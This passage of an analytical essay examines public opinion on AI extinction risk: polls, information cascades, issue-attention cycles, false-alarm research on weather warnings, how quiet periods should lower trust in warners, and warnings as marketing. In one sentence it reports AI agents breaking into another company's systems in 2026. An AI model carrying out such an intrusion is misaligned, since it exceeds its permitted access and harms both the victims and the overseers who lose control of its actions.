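Other surveys fit this explanation. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year, and that Democrats accounted for most of the rise. Fear of extinction also grew on the left. A general dislike of AI companies could explain both changes, but the causation could equally be reversed, with people opposing data centres because they already distrust AI.

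Lichtenberg also offers an explanation he calls less comfortable, the availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define this as a process in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so each repetition leads to more. The related idea of an information cascade explains how this can happen even if everyone reasons sensibly.

Suppose each person has a private impression of whether a claim is true, and each impression is right two times in three. People speak in turn, after hearing everyone before them. If the first two both say the claim is true, the third should agree even if his own impression is that it is false, because he has two impressions against one. Everyone after him is in the same position, so a thousand endorsements would reflect only two people's impressions. The chance that those two are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3,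 or one in nine.

Several Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon. Their support meant more than a repost because they knew things that outsiders didn't, but they worked for the same company and had presumably seen much of the same evidence.

Luck plays a large part in such processes. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in 2006 in which more than 14,000 people could download songs by unknown bands from a website. When visitors could see what earlier visitors had chosen, popular songs became more popular, and the same song could be a hit in one group and fail in another. Coxon's post may have spread partly because a few large accounts happened to share it early. Kuran and Sunstein's theory applies to both true and false warnings, so the size of his audience is not evidence for or against his claim.

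A cascade can explain how fast the post spread, but not the fear behind it, because 53% of Americans had already told Yahoo News and YouGov eleven months earlier that AI was likely to destroy humanity. The best-supported explanation for why Coxon's audience was so receptive is therefore that opinion had soured before March 2026. The incidents probably made his claim easier to believe, and imitation and luck account for much of the rest of the response. Measuring how much each factor contributed would require a survey of the people who shared his post.

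### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a pattern that seems to match this history. He argued that experts are typically alarmed about a public problem while everyone else ignores them, until some dramatic event brings it to public notice. People are then both frightened and confident that society can solve it. Gradually they realise how much a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from what causes the problem. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place. Afterwards the problem gets less attention than at its peak but more than before its discovery, with occasional revivals, and the institutions created to address it usually survive.

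The wave of 2014 and 2015 hardly got past the beginning of this cycle. In April 2015, 30% of Americans had not heard of artificial intelligence, so most of the 44% who told Monmouth pollsters they were worried about it had never considered the question before. The advocates had reached researchers and donors, but public interest was too low to fall much afterward.

The second wave fits Downs's account much better. ChatGPT was the dramatic event, and at Bletchley governments were confident that they could manage the risk together. By the Paris summit they were weighing the drawbacks of caution, and concern in YouGov's polls had fallen by about a fifth. Institutions also survived, as Downs predicted. Britain kept its institute under a new name, and the international scientific review that began at Bletchley still publishes reports.

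The wave of 2026 could be one of Downs's revivals, but his account allows for revivals at any time and sets no timetable, so almost any rise and fall would fit it. It would also have been hard to predict from his cycle that concern would start recovering in the spring of 2025, when there was no wave of attention. A decline after the summer of 2026 may not show up in polls for some time. In the seven months after April 2023, YouGov's figure dropped by only three points.

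Downs said the cycle applies to problems from which most people do not suffer directly, because nothing in daily life reminds them of the problem once news coverage declines. Extinction is an extreme case, since nobody has suffered from it. Electricity bills and lost jobs affect people directly. If voters connect AI with those, they may go on caring about AI for years while their interest in extinction fades.

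### Concern at the ballot box

People can tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity without having to put that concern ahead of others, as they would if they voted on it or paid to address it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but about as many want it to prioritise protecting workers. Poll answers give politicians little guidance when respondents call almost everything a priority.

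Before the congressional elections of November 2026, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) summarised a poll in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI. In the exit polls, voters who had to name the most important issue put the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News. AI did matter in the campaign, through its data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one nearby. Several winning candidates had campaigned on the issue. A politician could conclude that voters wanted cheaper electricity and quieter neighbourhoods, which are very different concerns from controlling superintelligence.

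In a September 2026 Opinium poll, almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had only cut down. This is weak evidence that people changed their behaviour, because people are poor judges of how much they use a product and why, and the pollsters suggested a reason in the question. The companies' usage records would show whether use had fallen.

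Voters may still act on a concern that was a low priority in one election. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, its director of political data compared AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court ended it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI risk matter as much to voters, and worried that it would take a crisis.

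## Whether repeated warnings lose their effect

In 2014, Nick Bostrom expected that anyone who gave a late warning about AI would have to answer for earlier warnings that had not come true. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, thought this was happening by December 2024, when he told a panel of AI experts that advocates of AI safety had a "crying wolf problem". He said that companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending, and people were starting to discount the predictions.

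Psychologists and weather researchers have studied for decades how people respond to false alarms, mostly about storms. How people should respond is a separate question, because the same years without a disaster should damage some warners' credibility much more than others'.

### Four kinds of fatigue

"Warning fatigue" is a loose name for at least four things.

| Kind | Why people respond less | What would single it out |
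|---|---|---|
| False-alarm effect | The event did not follow earlier warnings | Response falls after a false alarm but not after a correct warning |
| Habituation | They have met the same signal too often | Response falls even if every warning was correct |
| Weariness with the topic | They are tired of the subject | They avoid it whoever raises it, but may still believe it |
| Distrust of the warner | They doubt the speaker's motives or competence | The same message works when someone else delivers it |

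Hospital software interrupts doctors with so many alerts that they dismiss some without reading them, a familiar example of habituation. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier reviews of such alerts and noted that the criteria for identifying alert fatigue are poorly defined. If researchers can't agree on what counts as fatigue when a computer can record every dismissed alert, they will have more trouble identifying it in newspaper readers, whose responses to warnings aren't recorded in the same way.

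The kinds are also easy to confuse in a single person. In Carnation, Washington, a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again, she would probably feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether it was real. She has stopped trusting the siren but has not become used to it, since it still frightens her. Sounding it less often would not help unless it also became more accurate.

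### Tornadoes and hurricanes

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with higher and lower shares of false alarms, allowing for other influences such as the strength of the tornado. They estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the share was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas.

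This is the most worrying result in the literature, and it is based on deaths, which are a better measure than people's recollections of what they did. But Simmons and Sutter could not tell whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also have tornadoes that are harder to see coming, or differ in some other way that the analysis did not account for.

Surveys have produced mixed results. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues published a survey of 804 people in counties that had recently had tornado warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, yet the actual false alarm rate did not predict what people believed the rate to be. It is unclear how the rate could influence people who don't know it, though they may react to false alarms without keeping count of them.

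*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual share of false tornado warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were actually more likely to take it. The surveys relied on people's own accounts of what they did. On average, 87% or 88% of warnings in these counties were false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false, so the surveys can't show how people would behave if most warnings were right.

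In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's team interviewed 271 residents of two coastal towns about both evacuations. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. About a fifth said they would not leave for the next hurricane, but only a few of them blamed the false alarms. Their most common reason was that they thought their home was safe, or at least safer than anywhere else.

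Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor role. But Fran was the stronger storm, so more people might have left if Bertha had not missed them. Dow also thought that officials had lost credibility. When she asked residents for their most reliable source of information, 6% to 8% named the governor's office and 15% to 18% named the Weather Channel. Nobody had asked them before Bertha, though, so the governor's office may have had little credibility even then. Either way, residents still took hurricanes seriously, and they preferred to look at the storm's track and decide for themselves whether to leave.

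### Salt on the roads

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many false alarms each person experiences. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads, given a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), details what appears to be the same experiment, with 354 students in the analysis and 60 nights of decisions.

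Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads untreated cost $5,000 if they froze. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20% (1,000/5,000). LeClerc varied the number of false alarms by changing the minimum chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his counts.

| Computer advises salt from a freezing chance of | Nights it advises salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Total cost of always obeying |
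|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

Anyone who warns of a danger that is hard to predict has to choose between more false alarms and more missed events. Here, reducing the false-alarm rate from 68% to 53% meant missing 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and the cheapest policy was wrong nearly two times in three. Simmons and Sutter likewise estimated that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

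LeClerc and Joslyn found that a slightly lower false-alarm rate did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. Decisions were worse at both the highest and the lowest rates, and at the lowest rate the advice itself was poor. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were also told the chance of freezing.

Others have drawn opposite conclusions from this experiment. Lim and colleagues list it among studies that strongly suggest there is no false-alarm effect, while the press release, carried by InsuranceNewsNet as *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, reports a significant but moderate one. The experiment covered a narrow range of false-alarm rates, and even in the group with the fewest false alarms the computer was wrong more than half the time, so it can't show what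 happens when a source goes from being usually right to usually wrong.

In an earlier version of the game, people followed the computer's advice for an average of three nights before giving up on it. LeClerc also found that when the least accurate forecasts came first, trust did not recover after the forecasts improved, which is discouraging for any movement whose early forecasts were its least accurate.

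*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar game in which probabilities persuaded more people to take precautions than flat recommendations did. Flat recommendations were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because they conveyed false certainty, whereas a forecast of a 30% chance of ice is not clearly wrong when the road stays dry.

### Why the results differ, and what AI lacks

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Some count deaths, while others look at whether people remember going to the basement, what they say they will do in the next hurricane, or how they play a computer game. The same false alarm can affect each of these differently. Some warnings are also harder to obey than others. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, but leaving the coast can mean days away and paying for a hotel. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses*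 (2023), a briefing on this literature, says that warnings about hazards with a high share of false alarms have become less effective at prompting early action over time, and that openness by the agencies can limit the scepticism. False alarms probably reduce people's response somewhat, though by much less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. Some of Trainor's respondents counted a storm that changed direction as a near miss, while others called a warning false if their own property had not been at risk. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres, but the damage on any stretch of coast depended on the tide and the shape of the shore. A household that evacuated and came home to a dry street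 could say the forecasters were wrong, even though the storm was extreme.

Warnings about AI are far more open to this kind of dispute because nobody has agreed in advance which events would count as fulfilling them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one person could say that the predicted loss of control had begun, and another that the worst harm so far was only a computer break-in.

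Advocates of AI safety rarely name a date, and no authority can announce that the danger is over. A forecaster can count hits and misses after a hurricane season and work out a false-alarm rate, but human extinction could happen only once, so warnings about it have no such rate. One person also can't take shelter from it, and responding to the warning mostly means supporting a policy. Disbelief therefore carries less risk for a citizen, because his doubt alone will hardly affect what happens to him.

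### What a quiet period should do to belief

A listener can still estimate how far to lower their trust in a warner when nothing happens. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the warner's account of the danger is right, and that otherwise there is no danger. A quiet period is certain if the account is wrong, but if it is right, the chance of a quiet period depends on how likely the warner said the danger was to arrive in that time.

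Suppose a reader initially gives a warner a 50% chance of being right that a disaster will happen, and none has happened yet. If the warner put the chance of disaster by today at 5%, the chance of seeing none so far is 95% if he is right and 100% if he is wrong. The chance that he is right therefore falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or about 49%. If he put the chance of disaster by today at 50%, it falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 33%.

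| Share of the danger placed in the quiet period | Chance that the warner is right, after starting at 50% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 15% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

This calculation does not depend on the number of warnings. Someone who says every week for ten years that the danger lies mostly in the 2040s loses no more credibility than someone who says it once. Someone who keeps moving the date loses more. If a warner starts with a 50% chance of disaster, places half of it in one period, and then places half of what remains in the next, the chance falls to 20% after both periods pass quietly.

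A warning can be right about the danger but wrong about the date. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. His mistake is a good reason to distrust his dates, but a weaker reason to distrust his argument that machines could design better machines.

Even a large loss of trust need not change what the listener should do. In the road game, salting was worthwhile at any chance above 20%. If a precaution costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking at any chance above 1%, so a listener whose estimate falls from 50% to 33% should still take it. Lost trust matters much more when the precaution is expensive, as a long halt to AI development would be.

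The newest warnings are easier to test. In September 2026, Paul Christiano estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years. If nothing happens by September 2029, a listener who began at even odds between his account and one with no risk in that period should still give his a 46% chance of being right. Nikola Jurkovic put the risk at 50% by 2030, and if nothing happens by then, the same listener's confidence in his account should fall to 33%. Few earlier advocates predicted so much risk so soon, so the warnings of 2026 can damage the credibility of the people who made them more than most warnings from the previous 20 years.

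### The charge of crying wolf

People who argue that repeated warnings lose their effect often start with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

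By the standards of tornado warnings, OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, though a tentative one, since OpenAI had said it wasn't sure that withholding the full model was the right decision. But the warning was about fake news and spam, not human extinction. Someone who tracks each person's record might still count it against some of the people involved, such as Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

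The open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause, is harder to classify. The leading companies did not pause, and no catastrophe followed. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, opens by describing alarm that seems to be from 2026, then tells readers it dates from three and a half years earlier.

The letter gave no date for a disaster and did not claim that the next model would cause one. People often take precautions against unlikely events, such as buying fire insurance. But asking a whole industry to stop at once suggests that the danger is close, and readers could reasonably take it that way. Suppose a signatory privately believed that a tenth of the danger fell within the following three years. After those years passed without a disaster, the signatory should have lost almost no credibility with careful listeners, but may have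 lost a good deal with everyone else.

In the same month as Roose's remark, a writer who shares the advocates' concern asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. By early 2025 nobody had supplied one that met the writer's standard. This is weak evidence that none exist, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were probably sympathetic to the advocates. People who replied did point out some overreach. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy non-profit, had said that models trained with as few as 10^23 operations could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, although the public could already download a model above that threshold.

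The search also depended on a narrow definition that counted only forecasts of disaster. It therefore excluded two wrong forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast a singularity by 2021, and the Singularity Institute expected that its own AI would probably surpass people by 2020. A listener deciding whom to trust would hardly care that these forecasts were about the arrival of superhuman AI rather than disaster.

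Yudkowsky has since mostly refused to give dates. This protects him from another failed forecast, but it also leaves his listeners unable to work out how much an uneventful year should count against his warnings. The writer who had asked on Twitter for failed predictions was more specific, and conceded that the charge of crying wolf would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity had appeared within ten years.

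### Trains, the millennium bug and a black hole

On the panel with Roose, the investor Sarah Guo extended the charge to technology in general, saying that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Victorians did fear lunatics in railway carriages, and doctors speculated that the motion of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad. New Yorkers were reasonably alarmed by overhead wires in 1889, after one electrocuted a lineman in public, but neither of these was a fear of extinction.

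Failed predictions of mass death are a closer comparison. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Because he expected nearly all the danger to come within that decade, people had good reason to stop trusting his account when famines on that scale did not occur.

Every past extinction warning must be either a false alarm or still unresolved, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The history of these warnings should make people doubt anyone who claims to know when extinction will happen, but it can't show that extinction is impossible.

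The most common comparison is the year 2000 computer bug. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers worked on the problem for years, and governments and companies spent billions on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people remember it as a panic over nothing. If a listener had thought the warnings had a 50% chance of being right, and the repairs would have reduced a certain disaster to a 10% chance, a quiet New Year should have lowered the listener's estimate only to about 47%. The economist John Quiggin has argued against giving the repairs too much credit, since countries and small businesses that did little also had few serious failures.

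Advocates of AI safety could make the same defence and say that nothing terrible has happened because developers took precautions. This is unconvincing for the models of 2019 or 2023, which were probably too weak to cause the kind of catastrophe the advocates feared, whatever anyone did. Unlike the millennium bug, AI risk also has no known date, known repair or clear end.

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built it, could reassure the public that specialists in the relevant physics saw no danger. A worried person can't get the same reassurance about AI. Between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's 2023 survey, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

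### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Repeated warnings might also do harm by taking up too much attention or frightening people too much. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public talk about AI into hype, doom, denial and normalcy, and argues that stories of doom might draw attention away from AI's effects on people's health, relationships and education. She also worries that frightened people will reject useful technology or turn to violence, and cites an attack on Sam Altman's home in early 2026. Many AI ethics researchers also complained about distraction in 2023.

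Morris argues the point but does not test it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then said how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were generally more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

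This is good evidence that people can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, but it does not settle the wider dispute. A reader can worry about two things at once more easily than a newspaper can lead its front page with two stories or a legislature can pass two bills in the same week. The complaint of 2023 was largely about companies, funders and governments, and an experiment on individual readers can't test how those organisations use limited money and time. Participants also saw the headlines only briefly, so the results don't show the effect of reading such headlines for three years.

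### Which messages move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which warnings make people most willing to do something, such as sign a petition. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, using 18 short messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

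Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The four authors work for groups that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, including the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public. Their work gives them a reason to measure carefully which messages are effective, but also an interest in showing that the movement needs a new strategy of the kind they offer. The method also has limits. It ranks 18 messages against each other, so one must come last even if all are persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Choosing a message on a screen is also much easier than writing to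 a member of Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result to three habits of mind. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with things they can't connect to their own lives. All three explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these habits affect how people respond to AI. As further evidence, they cite web searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low through 2023 and afterwards.

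These findings are not evidence that repeated warnings have lost their effect. People may always have found talk of extinction remote, and nobody ran the same survey in 2015 or 2023 to show whether their reaction has changed. The survey also predates the break-ins and resignations of 2026, when one researcher's warning about extinction reached an enormous audience.

### Warnings as advertising

People can distrust a warning because they suspect the motive behind it, even if no earlier warning has proved false. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that extinction warnings help to sell AI. Investors have put so much money into AI companies, he reasons, that the companies have to be building the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could kill everyone. Customers who hear that AI could wipe out civilisation will also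 assume it can handle their work emails. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, so their executives have much to gain from sounding important.

The usual reply to the claim that AI companies invented the danger as marketing is that the warnings are older than the companies. Norbert Wiener published his in 1960, and Yudkowsky was warning about unfriendly AI years before anyone founded OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody in 2005 could expect to get rich from such warnings. Marketing departments therefore did not invent the danger, but a company can still find an old and sincere argument useful, so the age of the warnings does not show why a chief executive repeats them in 2026.

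Statements people made when they had nothing to sell are better evidence of their motives. OpenAI's founders wrote to each other about the danger in private emails in 2015, before they had a company or a product, although Altman was also trying to recruit Musk. The warnings also look like poor advertising, since some British adults told pollsters in 2026 that they were using AI less because of them. Businesses that use fear to sell usually direct it at someone else's product, as Thomas Edison did in the 1880s when he publicised the dangers of his rival's alternating current.

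Serazio thinks that a warning can be both true and a sales pitch, and that Coxon's and Amodei's are part of the sale "intentional or not". Because he does not claim that the warnings are insincere, his argument is harder to dismiss, but evidence about anyone's motives could not refute it either. His remaining claim is that hearing about extinction makes investors or customers value AI more highly. A researcher could test this by showing a warning to some investors but not others, and asking both groups what they would pay for shares in AI companies.

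Fair or not, the suspicion should apply most strongly to executives with shares to sell, and much less to Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, or to an employee who has just resigned. The coastal residents in Dow's study made a similar distinction when they preferred the Weather Channel to the governor. If the public discounts warnings from companies, it may give more weight to the same warnings from people outside them.

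### The study nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have measured warning fatigue about AI directly, by exposing people to warnings repeatedly over weeks or months and then checking whether a new one affects them less. Hoes and Gilardi measured only the immediate effect of headlines. In Trippenbach's survey, each person saw each message about three times on average, but only so that the researchers could rank the messages.

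Opinion polls give indirect evidence of whether repeated warnings lose their effect. In YouGov's series, concern about AI ending the human race fell after the spring of 2023, as it would if people were tiring of the warnings. But it regained most of that loss in the spring of 2025 while the warnings continued, which simple fatigue would not explain. The earlier fall could still have come from false alarms, boredom, distrust or a change in the news, and the polls can't distinguish between these causes.

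A proper test would randomly assign people to hear no warnings, a few or many, and vary who gives them. Some would learn that an earlier forecast had failed. Months later, everyone would get the same new warning and a chance to act on it, for example by writing to a representative. If people who had heard more warnings responded less, even without knowing about the failed forecast, that would suggest habituation or weariness. If only those who knew about the failed forecast responded less, that would be a false-alarm effect. If a new speaker restored the response, people had probably come to distrust the old one.

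Researchers could also use a forecast that is already public. Daniel Kokotajlo expects the intelligence explosion to be under way in 2027. If someone interviewed the same few thousand people about him and AI risk now and in January 2028, the changes in their answers would show how a failed or correct forecast affects belief in the danger.
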